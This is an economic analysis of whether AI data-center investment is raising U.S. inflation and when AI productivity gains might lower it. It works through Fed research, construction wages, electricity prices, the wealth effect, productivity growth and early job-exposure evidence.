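*Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate all three. This Fed research is the source of the $1.5 trillion figure that Cook cited in May. It uses records from Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks building projects, and counts only U.S. data centers. A project's value generally includes the servers as well as the building. From 2019 to 2022, companies announced about $7 billion of these projects a year. In the first nine months of 2025, they announced more than $900 billion.

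In the past, developers abandoned about a third of planned data centers. The rest took an average of about 11 months to go from plan to groundbreaking, and a $1 billion project took about 19 months to build. Brandsaas and colleagues give each planned project a one-in-three chance of being abandoned, spread the cost of the remaining projects evenly over their construction periods, and add up the spending. In 1,000 simulations based on the plans known in September 2025, annualized spending rises from about $60 billion at the end of 2024 to an average of $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

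The range around that average is wide, from about $240 billion at the 5th percentile to $450 billion at the 95th, because a few giant projects make up so much of the total. The average project announced in 2025 was worth nearly $2 billion, but the median was only about $216 million. The outcome for 2027 is even less certain because it depends on plans that companies had not yet made. Brandsaas and colleagues' forecasts for the end of that year range from about $360 billion to $930 billion.

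Much of the money goes abroad. One estimate from Fed research assumes that buildings account for 30% of spending and high-tech equipment for 70%, and that the United States imports 80% of the equipment. The domestic share is then 30% plus a fifth of 70%, or 44%. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), also Fed research, likewise finds that imports offset much of the investment's contribution to economic growth in quarters when imports rose sharply.

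Applying these ratios reduces Cook's $2 trillion. If companies abandon a third of it, about $1.3 trillion remains, and 44% of that is about $590 billion. Over three years, that would be nearly $200 billion a year, or about 0.6% of an economy of a little over $30 trillion. This rough estimate assumes that all the projects are in the United States and ignores the part already spent, and developers with signed customers may abandon fewer projects than in the past. Still, it is a better guide than the full $2 trillion to the pressure on American workers and power plants.

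A larger count appeared a month after the speech. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's tally of what Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to spend on data centers, leases and energy. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-center leases that have not yet begun, with payments spread over as long as 30 years.

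The Bloomberg total also includes items unrelated to AI, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's content licenses and some of Meta's consumer hardware, and it leaves out existing leases and debt. It cannot be added to Cook's figure because the two may overlap. If a developer announces a data center and Meta agrees to rent it, the building may appear in a count of announced projects and the rent in a count of commitments. Construction puts pressure on prices while it is under way, but a rent payment due in 2050 does not put pressure on prices in 2026.

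Two other counts show how fast the plans have grown. Industrial Info, a market research firm, at one point tracked about 1,800 projects worth $1.39 trillion that were due to start between 2025 and 2027, up from $841 billion five months earlier. Construction Dive (2026), a trade publication, reports that the number of planned projects in one database tripled between mid-March and late August 2026. The number of operating data centers in the database also more than doubled in that time. Data centers take so long to build that some of both increases probably came from better coverage.

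The largest tech companies had already spent more than $1 trillion by July, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026). This is compatible with Cook's remark that only a fraction of the plans had been carried out, because her total consists mostly of future projects. The rating company Fitch expects the top five companies to spend $750 billion on data centers in 2026, three-quarters of it for AI, according to *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026).

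The Census Bureau's figure is much lower, at an annual pace of $85 billion. Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, reports that it had risen 73% in a year. It covers work on the buildings but not the servers and racks inside them, so of these figures it best reflects demand for American construction workers.

| Count | Amount | What it covers |
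|---|---|---|
| Cook, September 2026 | $2 trillion | Announced AI investment, mostly unspent |
| Brandsaas and colleagues, September 2025 | Over $1 trillion | US data centers still in planning, with equipment |
| Industrial Info | $1.39 trillion | US projects due to start in 2025–27 |
| Bloomberg, October 2026 | Over $3 trillion | Five companies' future leases and purchases, some unrelated to AI |
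| Fitch, for 2026 | $750 billion | One year's data-center spending by five companies |
| Census Bureau, reported October 2026 | $85 billion a year | Work on US data-center buildings, without servers |

### Construction workers

Data-center construction spending rose 73% to $85 billion, an increase of about $36 billion. Total U.S. construction spending is a little over $2 trillion a year, so data centers account for about 4% of it, and the increase for less than 2%. The increase is too small to cause a general shortage of builders.

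Data-center spending can still cause a shortage of particular skills. Data centers need a lot of wiring and cooling, and in May Cook singled out the specialty trades, which include electricians and plumbers, as the part of construction where wages had picked up. Suppose data-center projects employ 4% of all construction workers but 15% of electricians. If those projects double, builders need 4% more workers overall but 15% more electricians. Training an electrician takes years, so in the meantime wages rise until other customers postpone their projects.

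The effect on inflation is slow because new buildings count as investment, not consumption, so the PCE index excludes them. If electrical work makes up 10% of the cost of an apartment building and rises 10% in price, the building costs 1% more. The landlord may recover that through higher rents, but over many years and only if tenants will pay. Construction wages are therefore more useful as an early sign of strain than as an explanation for inflation in 2026.

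Retirements and lower immigration could also explain the higher wages, since both can make skilled workers scarce. If data centers were the main cause, pay should have risen faster for electricians than for roofers, and faster in Virginia, which leads the states in planned projects, than in states with few data centers. A national average for the specialty trades cannot separate these explanations.

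The pressure in any one place may also be brief. Construction jobs at a data center are temporary, as the think tank Brookings notes, and developers of large projects often promise only dozens to a few hundred permanent jobs. Once the building is finished, its electricians are available again unless another project starts nearby. But if builders complete the projects in Cook's $2 trillion on the assumptions above, spending on the buildings alone would be about $130 billion a year for three years, roughly 50 percent more than the current record. Wages in the scarce trades would then probably rise further.

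Shortages might also slow the buildout. Brandsaas and colleagues point to signs of strain in land, labor, equipment, power and capital, and note that delays would push spending into later years. Demand would then peak lower but last longer, making a burst of inflation less likely and continued upward pressure on prices beyond 2027 more likely.

### Electricity and water

Household electricity makes up roughly 1.3% of the PCE index, so the 5% rise that Cook cited added about 0.065 percentage points to inflation (0.013 × 5). If electricity prices had risen at the overall inflation rate of 3.4%, they would have added about 0.045 points, so their faster rise accounts for only about 0.02 points.

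Businesses use electricity too, and may pass on their higher costs through the prices of what they sell. Even if this doubled the effect, the whole 5% rise would have added only 0.13 percentage points to inflation. Core inflation excludes household electricity bills, so they cannot explain why core prices were rising faster than 2%, although businesses' power costs may have contributed a little.

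It is harder to tell how much of the 5% came from data centers. In 2023 they used about 4.4% of the country's electricity, and one projection has that share tripling by 2028, according to Gillin. But their effect on prices can be much larger than their share of consumption, especially where the grid has little spare capacity.

PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from New Jersey to Chicago, holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to supplying electricity when demand peaks. The highest bid needed to meet demand sets the price they all receive. For example, if the region needs 100 units of capacity and the highest bid needed is $100 per unit, customers pay $10,000. If data centers raise the need to 105 units and the highest bid needed rises to $150, customers pay $15,750. The data centers use less than 5% of the capacity but add $5,750 to the cost, which is 37% of the new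 total.

The estimate for PJM itself is close to that invented figure. Data centers accounted for 40% of capacity costs in what was then the latest auction, according to *Data Bytes*, the law firm Duane Morris' newsletter on the industry. This is strong evidence that they raise costs in that region, but capacity is only one part of an electricity bill. If capacity makes up 15% of a household's bill, data centers would account for 6% of the bill. That would be the total effect, built up over several years, not a one-year rise. Customers elsewhere may see a much smaller effect.

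Data centers can lower other customers' electricity bills. Much of what people pay for electricity covers poles, wires and substations, which cost about the same however much power flows through them. A utility that spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that cost. If a data center buys another 1 billion kilowatt-hours and the existing network can handle it, the charge falls to about 9.1 cents. If serving the data center adds $200 million a year to the cost of the network, the charge rises to about 10.9 cents, unless regulators make the data center pay for the extra lines.

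Fuel prices, storm repairs and the replacement of old equipment also affect bills. Cook's claim that the buildout was at least partly responsible for the 5% rise is therefore reasonable, but attributing the whole rise to AI would be wrong. 华尔街见闻 comes close to doing so when it reports that data-center investment pushed up electricity and water costs by about 5%.

The case that AI is raising water prices is weaker. Gillin reports that a large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people. That could strain a small town's supply. But 100 data centers using that much would need only as much water as 5 million people, about 1.5% of the US population. Water bills also pay largely for pipes and treatment plants, whose costs rise for many reasons besides data centers. If water and sewer bills make up half a percent of household spending, a 5% rise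 in those bills adds about 0.025 percentage points to inflation.

Together, the increases in electricity and water prices directly added about 0.09 points to inflation, which was 1.4 points above the target on the revised figures. They affect households that struggle with their bills more than they affect the national index. Their effect could grow if data centers' power use rises as fast as forecast, since building power plants and transmission lines takes years.

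### Core goods and tariffs

Cook also said that the prices of core goods (goods other than food and energy) had risen at an annual pace above 3% in 2026, according to Once. This matters more for inflation because core goods make up roughly a quarter of core PCE, so a 3% increase adds about 0.75 percentage points to core inflation.

But the core goods figure is poor evidence that AI is raising prices outside its own sector, because core goods include computers and software. Mehrotra and Waugh estimate that video and computer equipment accounts for about 0.3 of those 0.75 points. That leaves about 0.45 points for all other core goods, which implies their prices rose about 2%.

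Tariffs, which added 0.2 to 0.4 points in the same study, could explain much of the rest. That would leave 0.05 to 0.25 points for everything else, including any effect of the buildout on the cost of making cars, furniture or appliances. The remainder could be somewhat larger, because the periods do not match exactly and some of the tariff effect falls on electronics. But most of the rise in core goods prices seems to come from tariffs and the AI goods whose prices Cook thought the Fed should not fight.

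The shares of core goods inflation due to tariffs and AI may have changed during the year. If tariffs have mostly finished raising the price level, as Cook judged in August, but core goods prices keep rising at 3%, tariffs will explain less of the increase and AI may explain more. If prices of core goods other than computers, software and other electronics rose faster without new tariffs, that would support Cook's concern that the pressure is spreading.

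### Rising share prices

Unlike the other channels, the wealth effect does not require anyone to build anything. If investors expect AI to make companies more profitable, they bid up share prices at once. Shareholders feel richer and may save less, retire earlier or spend more on travel and restaurants. The productivity gains that would justify the higher share prices come later, if at all, so demand rises before the economy can produce more. Soto and colleagues describe such a gap, with financial markets reacting strongly to news about AI while data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad change.

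Households spend only a small part of a gain in share prices each year, partly because they know prices may fall again. Economists commonly estimate that they spend a few cents of each dollar. If AI enthusiasm adds $5 trillion to the value of American households' shares, each cent spent per dollar of that gain would amount to $50 billion a year.

| Extra spending per dollar of gain | Extra spending a year | Share of consumer spending |
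|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $100 billion | 0.5% |
| 3 cents | $150 billion | 0.7% |
| 5 cents | $250 billion | 1.1% |

The last column assumes consumer spending of $22 trillion a year. At 3 cents, the extra spending is not far below the nearly $200 billion a year of domestic demand implied by Cook's $2 trillion of AI projects. It also goes directly to consumption, which the PCE index covers, while much of the data-center money goes to buildings and equipment.

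A 0.7% rise in spending would raise prices by less than 0.7%, because some of the money buys imports and some leads restaurants and hotels to serve more customers with the staff they have. If a third of the increase ended up in higher prices, the price level would rise by a little over 0.2%. That is more than twice the combined direct effect of electricity and water, but it would happen once, probably spread over a year or two. The wealth effect would keep adding to inflation only if share prices kept rising faster than usual.

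August's spending figures offer some support for this channel, because consumption grew strongly even though pay was lagging behind prices and consumer confidence was very low. The wealthiest tenth of households own most shares, so their spending could rise while most people felt worse off. But one month is weak evidence, and households can also spend more than they earn by borrowing or drawing on savings.

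It is also hard to tell how much of the rise in share prices is due to AI. Shares go up for other reasons, including higher profits from unrelated businesses. A strong economy can also raise profits while making people's jobs safer, and people may spend more because their jobs are safer. In that case, a simple comparison of share prices and spending would exaggerate the wealth effect.

This channel can reverse faster than the others. If investors lost faith in AI and the total value of shares fell by $5 trillion, spending would tend to fall by a similar amount, and companies would probably abandon more of their planned data centers at the same time. These cutbacks would ease inflation but also threaten jobs.

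### Weak housing investment

The main argument against Cook's concern is that AI investment has so far replaced other investment. Weak housing has kept total private investment flat as a share of the economy, even though the five largest data-center investors are projected to spend the equivalent of nearly a fifth of the current total in 2027. The Minneapolis Fed calls the net effect on the economy "something of a wash". Alisdair McKay, an economist there, said one would expect an opportunity as good as AI to increase total investment, but "we have not done that in the aggregate".

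His colleague Cristina Arellano points out that the technology sector produces about 15% of US output but accounts for only 7% of consumption, so its growth puts less upward pressure on underlying interest rates than consumer-led growth would. She still thinks that AI increases price pressures in the short and medium run, but that other changes in the economy are offsetting much of this for now.

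The argument holds up well for total demand. If home builders spend $100 billion less and data-center builders spend $100 billion more, demand is no closer to exceeding what the economy can produce. It may even be further from doing so, because home building relies mostly on American labor and materials, while more than half of data-center spending goes to imports.

Workers who lose housing jobs cannot always move to data-center projects. A carpenter who loses work on a housing development cannot wire a data center. According to ConstructConnect (2026), a firm that tracks building projects, data-center work generally goes only to the largest and most capable contractors. But electricians who used to wire houses might retrain for larger sites, and laborers, truck drivers and concrete suppliers can serve either kind of project if it is close enough. Weak housing investment should therefore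 hold down construction wages generally, while leaving shortages in the trades that data centers use most.

A slump in home building does even less to relieve the power grid. The unbuilt homes would have used some electricity, but a large data center can need as much as a city and is often located where few new homes were planned. The slump also doesn't offset the wealth effect, because people whose shares have risen can spend more on travel or medical care however many homes are built.

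The AI boom is also partly responsible for the weakness in housing. High interest rates are one reason, but the Minneapolis Fed says that data centers also raise the cost of construction inputs and could attract funds that might otherwise go into housing. To that extent, the offset is the expected result of higher prices for shared resources, with AI companies getting workers and money that home builders would otherwise use.

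That keeps total demand down in the short run but pushes up rents later, because fewer new homes mean more competition for existing ones. Housing also has a much larger weight in the PCE index than electricity, water or computers. If it makes up 15% of the index and several years of weak building leave rents 2% higher than they would otherwise have been, the price level would be about 0.3% higher. That is more than three times the direct effect of a year's rise in electricity and water prices.

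## When productivity gains would lower inflation

Cook expected productivity gains from AI to ease this upward pressure modestly, but not in 2026. In his November 2025 speech *AI and the economy*, Vice Chair Philip Jefferson gave the usual reason for expecting this, which is that higher productivity can lower production costs and so hold down prices.

### From productivity to prices

A worker who earns $40 an hour and makes 20 parts an hour costs the employer $2 a part. That $2 is the unit labor cost. If the wage rises 4%, to $41.60, and output rises 2%, to 20.4 parts an hour, the labor cost of a part rises about 2%, to $2.04. For small changes, the rule is:

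growth in unit labor costs = wage growth − productivity growth

If AI raises productivity growth from 2% to 2.5% and wages still rise 4%, unit labor costs rise 1.5% a year instead of 2%. Whether inflation also falls by half a point depends on who gets the benefit.

| Who gets the extra half point | Wage growth | Productivity growth | Unit labor cost growth | Inflation | Growth in real pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
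| No extra gain | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Customers | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Workers | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Shareholders | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Productivity gains lower inflation only if companies pass them on to customers through their prices. If workers get the gains as bigger raises instead, they can buy just as much, so AI could raise living standards as much as Cook hopes without lowering inflation. With unemployment low and pay lagging behind prices, workers had a reason to ask for more and some power to get it. Shareholders are likely to benefit first, because a company that adopts AI before its rivals can keep its prices unchanged and earn more on each sale until they catch up.

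Labor is also only part of a firm's costs. If it accounts for 60% of them and the other costs keep rising as before, slowing the growth of unit labor costs by half a percentage point slows total cost growth by 0.3 points. Inflation stays lower only while productivity is growing faster than it used to. If AI raises output per hour by an extra 2.5% over five years and then adds nothing more, prices stay lower than they would have been, but inflation goes back to its old rate.

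A half-point gain in productivity growth would therefore lower inflation by perhaps 0.3 to 0.5 points. "Modest" is a fair word for that, since core inflation was one point above the target on the revised figures. For AI alone to bring core inflation back to 2%, it would have to raise productivity growth by at least a point, and companies would have to pass the entire gain on to customers.

### Productivity growth in 2025 and 2026

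American productivity was already growing quickly. In a March speech, Philadelphia Fed president Anna Paulson (2026) said that productivity outside farming had grown by an average of 2.6% a year over the previous couple of years, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a May speech in Iceland, St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem (2026) said that growth was strong in the second and third quarters of 2025 but slowed to 1.6% in the fourth and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026.

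A single quarter's productivity figure is unreliable because statisticians calculate it from separate estimates of output and hours, and both can be wrong. If output grows 2.5% and hours grow 0.5%, productivity grows about 2%. If revisions lower output growth to 2% and raise growth in hours to 0.8%, productivity growth falls to about 1.2%. Musalem's staff therefore used a model that divides the past into periods of fast and slow productivity growth and estimates which kind the economy is in. It estimated a 25% probability that the United States was in a fast-growth period in early 2026.

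Neither Musalem nor Paulson quantified AI's share of the recent gains. Musalem called AI a plausible contributor but probably not the only one, since companies had spent several years investing in many kinds of automation as labor and other costs rose. Paulson thought any big effects were mostly still to come. In August the Minneapolis Fed described disinflation from AI as possible but not yet evident.

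In November, Mary Daly (2026) compared AI with earlier technologies in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*, using a chart of ten-year average productivity growth. Electrification produced a large, long rise, and the internet produced a smaller one. She said AI "doesn't look quite there", although enthusiasts had said it would outdo electrification. But a ten-year average could hardly show an effect that large so soon, because even two years of growth a full percentage point faster would have raised it by only 0.2 points.

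Recent fast productivity growth creates a difficulty for Cook's forecast, because to lower inflation from its current level, AI has to raise productivity growth above its current rate, not just above the low rate of the 2010s. Paulson sets out three paths. On the low path, recent gains mostly reflect firms' adjustments after the pandemic, and growth eventually returns to between 1% and 1.5%. On the medium path, AI produces a surge in growth over roughly the next three to five years, after which growth settles at about 2.25%. On the high path, growth stays above 2.25% permanently. The formula converts each path into unit labor costs, assuming that wages rise 4% a year.

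| Path | Productivity growth | Unit labor cost growth |
|---|---|---|
| Recent average | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Low | 1% to 1.5% | 2.5% to 3% |
| Medium, after the surge | 2.25% | 1.75% |
| High | Above 2.25% | Below 1.75% |

On the low path, labor costs would rise faster and add to inflation. Even on the medium path, they would eventually rise faster than their recent average. AI could add meaningfully to productivity growth and still only replace the post-pandemic gains that are running out.

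Labor costs also don't seem to explain much of the inflation of 2026. If pay was rising 3.3% a year, just below the rate of inflation, and productivity was growing 2.6%, unit labor costs would be rising only 0.7%. Even if productivity was growing at the weak first-quarter rate of 0.8%, they would be rising 2.5%, less than core inflation. Paulson saw no signs in March that the labor market was contributing to inflation. Faster productivity growth would therefore have to offset price increases that came mostly from other sources, including tariffs, oil and chips.

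### Why the gains take time

Firms have to spend money and working hours on a new technology before they benefit from it. Musalem mentions new software, training and changes to how work is done. Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $20 million of output a year. The company takes five of them off their usual jobs for a year to redesign procedures around AI and train everyone else. Output falls to $19 million, so measured productivity falls 5%. The next year the five return to their jobs and the company produces $22 million. Measured productivity rises almost 16%, although the company is only 10% more productive than when it started.

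The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of measured productivity dips before it climbs. Part of the dip comes from how output is measured. The five employees produced something valuable, a better way of working, but statisticians do not count it as output. Their work does not ease inflation in the first year, because customers cannot buy a company's new procedures, and the company still pays 100 people while having less to sell.

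Another reason for the delay, according to Syverson (2018), is that firms must accumulate enough of the new kind of capital to affect the whole economy. A tool that makes 1% of workers 20% more productive raises national output by about 0.2%. Syverson also noted that current productivity growth does not predict future growth. This helps the optimists' case, because it means the weak quarters Musalem cites are a poor guide to growth in 2029.

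Some people's suspicion that large productivity gains have already arrived, but are missing from the statistics, needs supporting evidence. Syverson tested a similar explanation for the earlier productivity slowdown. Some people had argued that the statistics failed to count benefits from the internet. If that were right, the slowdown should have been worse in countries where information technology mattered more, but it was not. Estimates of the uncounted benefits were also too small to explain the slowdown. These findings may not apply to AI.

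Computers offer a rough guide to the length of the delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3% after 1995, according to *Lessons from Past Productivity Booms*, a 2004 talk by Roger Ferguson, then the Fed's vice chairman. Governor Michael Barr said in a February 2026 speech that generative AI had spread since 2022 about as fast as the personal computer did after 1984, according to *Fed Officials on AI* (2026), a table of officials' remarks by the investment research firm Yardeni Research. The productivity pickup came 11 years after 1984, and the same delay after 2022 would put an AI pickup in 2033. This is only one precedent, and its dates are loose because businesses had used large computers long before 1984, but it suggests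 a wait longer than "a few years".

### Spending before the gains arrive

The wealth effect is one way that expected productivity gains raise spending before those gains occur. It is part of what economists call a news shock, in which learning something about the future changes what people do now. Musalem applies the term to AI.

The size of the expected gain matters because households may spend future income before they earn it. A family earning $80,000 that gets a single 1% increase in income has $800 more a year and no reason to spend more than that. If the family expects an extra 1% every year for ten years, it expects its income to reach about $88,400. It may then buy a bigger car on credit and spend an extra $2,000 in the first year, when its income has risen by only $800. If millions of families do the same, spending grows faster than output and prices rise.

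Musalem draws this distinction for the whole economy. When a productivity gain is short-lived, lower costs tend to matter more and inflation falls. When people expect faster growth to last, the increase in demand is larger and may outweigh the lower costs. This also tends to raise the neutral rate. The more people believe in an economic transformation, the more they may spend before it comes, which could delay relief from inflation.

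That argument may be weakest for ordinary families. Consumer confidence was very low in September, and a worker who expects AI to threaten her job has reason to save. Much of the early spending comes instead from companies building data centers and from households that own a lot of shares. The evidence of early demand from these groups is good and does not depend on how the typical family feels about AI.

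In a July speech published by the Federal Reserve, Jefferson defined a demand shock as one that first changes spending without directly affecting what the economy can produce, and a supply shock as one that tends to affect that capacity. At a conference in Brazil on November 19, he said AI could be both, at different times. *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026) reports that he described the AI buildout as raising demand and inflation now. Jefferson gave no estimate of when productivity might begin to push prices down.

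Six days earlier, Jefferson had devoted a whole speech to the subject at the University of California, San Diego. It was titled "New Technology, Old Questions", according to Newsroom America's *Fed Vice Chair Jefferson to Discuss Productivity Puzzles and the Macroeconomy* (2026). EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026) reports his view that AI could raise productive capacity "substantially but gradually", that the size and timing of the gains were uncertain, and that investment was already putting pressure on resources and prices. Like Cook, he described price pressure first and productivity gains later, but he did not give her time frame of the "next few years".

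### Warsh's supply-side view

Kevin Warsh puts more weight on what AI may do for supply. Before he became chairman, he argued that AI could be a powerful disinflationary force (Schmedders, 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). He has since described productivity gains from AI as a positive supply shock that would let the economy grow faster without more inflation. If capacity grows 3% a year instead of 2%, spending can also grow a percentage point faster without putting extra pressure on prices.

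The late 1990s are the best evidence for this view. Companies were investing heavily in information technology and share prices were soaring, much as in 2026. Fed officials expected inflation to rise, but Paulson recounts that it never did. Productivity growth had doubled from 1.5% to 3% a year, and after eight years at the higher rate, output per hour was about 12% higher than it would have been on the old trend. Musalem says underlying consumer price inflation fell from around 3% toward 2%. This suggests that a technology boom can raise demand and lower inflation at the same time if the productivity gains come soon enough.

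Other forces also helped lower inflation in those years. Musalem lists a shrinking government deficit, savings on defense after the Cold War, growing world trade, and a recession in Asia that made commodities cheaper. He says such forces are now absent or working in the opposite direction. Computers were also getting cheaper every year while companies stocked up on them, whereas in 2026 the AI boom was making them more expensive. Even with these other forces, inflation fell by only about one point in the 1990s when productivity growth rose by 1.5 points, so a half-point rise from AI is unlikely to lower it much.

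Warsh was more tentative at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where central bankers meet each August. Irwin quotes him calling AI "potentially a new factor of production", which would put it alongside labor and capital. This may be the boldest version of the supply-side case. Most inventions help people work, so the number of workers limits what the economy can make. If AI can do a job from start to finish, companies can expand by running more AI, and capacity could grow much faster than it ever did with computers.

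Running more AI takes more chips, power and data centers, which companies were struggling to get in 2026. If AI is a new factor of production, the eventual productivity gain would be larger, but it would not come sooner, because the economy has to build the AI first. Cook thought that building it was raising prices.

Warsh then asked whether AI would cause a significant and lasting rise in productivity, "And if so, when?" He did not answer, so Cook's forecast does not contradict what he said there. The two differ more in emphasis than in prediction. Warsh has also asked a task force on jobs and productivity to recommend improvements to Fed policymaking by the end of the year. Its members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic.

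### What AI can do and what firms have adopted

The most serious objection to a long delay is that people have repeatedly underestimated AI. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in October 2026 that it had advanced faster than most forecasts. If he is right, economists may also be underestimating how soon it will affect the economy. Estimates of the delay are based on the spread of electricity and computers, which could not help install themselves. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and most offices can use it over the internet, without the rewiring that factories needed for electricity.

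Todd's evidence is about AI systems' capabilities, but inflation depends on how companies use them. In November, economists told Warsh that firms, not the technology, set the pace of AI adoption, and that use of AI was "wide but shallow" (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026).

Surveys indicate that AI use is widespread. According to Yardeni Research's summary of Barr's February speech, 79% of large firms used AI in 2025, up from 33% in 2023. The share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 30.1% in December 2024 to 45.9% by mid-2025, according to research Jefferson cited in his November 2025 speech. Musalem says 77% of the St. Louis Fed's staff use an approved AI tool.

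About a third of the workers who had adopted AI, or about 15% of all workers, said they used it daily. Suppose they use it for a quarter of their working hours and it saves them a fifth of the time on those tasks. The saving is then about 0.8% of all hours worked (0.15 × 0.25 × 0.2). The quarter and the fifth are invented, but they make it possible to compare the effects of better AI and deeper use.

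| | Workers using AI daily | Share of their hours | Time saved on those tasks | Saving in all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15% | 25% | 20% | 0.8% |
| AI twice as good, same use | 15% | 25% | 40% | 1.5% |
| Same AI, deeper use | 30% | 50% | 20% | 3.0% |

Doubling what the technology saves adds less to productivity than doubling both the number of daily users and the time they spend with it. Moving from the first row to the last over four years would raise annual productivity growth by a little more than half a percentage point. That is roughly the gain in the example at the start, and it requires no further advance in AI. Better AI does encourage deeper use, though, and these survey figures were more than a year old when Warsh met the economists, so the adoption gap may have narrowed a good deal since.

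Executives gave Warsh more dramatic figures at a conference at the San Francisco Fed on November 16. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of developing a new feature by 80%. Both figures describe the same gain, because an engineer who builds five features in the time one used to take builds each at a fifth of the cost. If engineering makes up a tenth of a company's expenses and the company builds no more features than before, the gain cuts its total costs by 8%. If it builds five times as many, its costs do not fall, and customers get a better product at the same price.

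Erik Wexler, the head of the hospital system Providence, said AI tools that transcribe appointments were saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. Treating more patients in those hours would lower the cost of each visit. But one of the doctors called the change "life-changing", which suggests they may be using the time to go home earlier. That benefits doctors but leaves the hospital's wage bill and prices unchanged.

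New companies may be the quickest to turn better AI into higher productivity, because they have no old procedures to replace. Brown reports that startups are more willing than established firms to let AI develop products and fix bugs by itself. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said twice as many new businesses were launching on its platform each week as a year earlier. Some of that growth could reflect Stripe's success in winning customers, and new companies employ few people at first. But if they undercut older rivals, they could force established firms to cut prices sooner.

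Andreessen expected the gains to be limited for a different reason. He said innovation raises productivity and lowers prices in fast-changing industries such as technology and media, but regulation, weak competition and other barriers hinder this in health care, education and housing. A venture capitalist has an interest in blaming regulation, and Wexler's doctors show that AI can change some work in health care without new laws. But health care, education and housing are among households' largest expenses, so AI could make software much cheaper without lowering the total price index much.

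Musalem describes a related problem, which the economist William Baumol identified in 1967. Suppose fast-changing industries account for 20% of the economy and their productivity grows 6% a year, while the rest of the economy's grows 1%. Average growth is then 2%. If AI doubles the fast industries' growth to 12%, the average rises to 3.2%. But their products also get cheaper, and people who already have enough software spend the savings on medical care and schools. If the fast industries' share shrinks to 10% as a result, the average falls back to 2.1%. Spending instead moves toward the fastest-improving industries when people readily substitute their products for others, for example by asking an AI system a question they would once have taken to a lawyer.

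### Five to ten years, or a few

In February 2026, seven months before the Oakland speech, Cook said on a panel that AI's effects might take five to ten years to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics, Bloomberg reported. That would be between 2031 and 2036, whereas disinflation "within the next few years" suggests 2028 or 2029.

The two can be consistent because a gain can affect prices before anyone can identify it in the data. Suppose productivity growth in a single quarter typically differs from the underlying trend by 2.5 percentage points. Averaging 25 quarters, or just over six years, reduces the typical error to half a point (2.5 ÷ √25), about what economists would need to be confident that the trend had risen by a full point. Confirming a half-point rise the same way would take 25 years. Better methods than a simple average can shorten the wait, but Paulson also thinks it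 will probably take years to tell her three paths apart.

This way of reconciling Cook's remarks works only if the early gains are small. If AI raised productivity growth by two points, the change would show up well before 2031. A rise of a few tenths could lower inflation by a few tenths without being visible in either set of figures, and its effect would be hard to distinguish from that of a fall in oil prices or the end of a tariff. Cook may also have become more optimistic about the timing between February and September. Either way, her claim that the gains would come too late for 2026 has much better support than her claim that they would come within a few years. Saphir reports that three days after the Oakland speech, Cook said she worried about when the gains would come.

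## Jobs now and in the coming transition

The productivity gains that Cook hopes will lower inflation could also put people out of work, because a firm whose employees produce more needs fewer of them unless its sales grow. In Oakland she said that evidence of widespread disruption was limited at present, but that workers risked a painful transition in the medium term. Economists can check the first claim against payroll and hiring records, but whether the second proves right depends mostly on how quickly new work replaces old.

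### How researchers measure exposure to AI

Nobody records which jobs AI has eliminated, and an employer that hires two trainees instead of five does not have to say why. Researchers therefore score occupations by their exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and compare employment in more and less exposed occupations.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced a widely used set of exposure scores by having GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, its exposure is 0.6.

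These scores describe what AI could do, not what employers use it for. Anthropic publishes an alternative measure based on what people ask its Claude models to do. This measure separates requests that hand a task over to AI from requests for help with a task.

The exposure scores also go out of date. AI can do much more now than when GPT-4 came out in 2023, so some occupations that researchers count as less exposed may no longer be. If employers are hiring fewer people in those occupations too, comparing them with more exposed occupations understates AI's effect.

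### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. The firms together had between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

Total employment at these firms rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These figures are good evidence for Cook's claim about the present.

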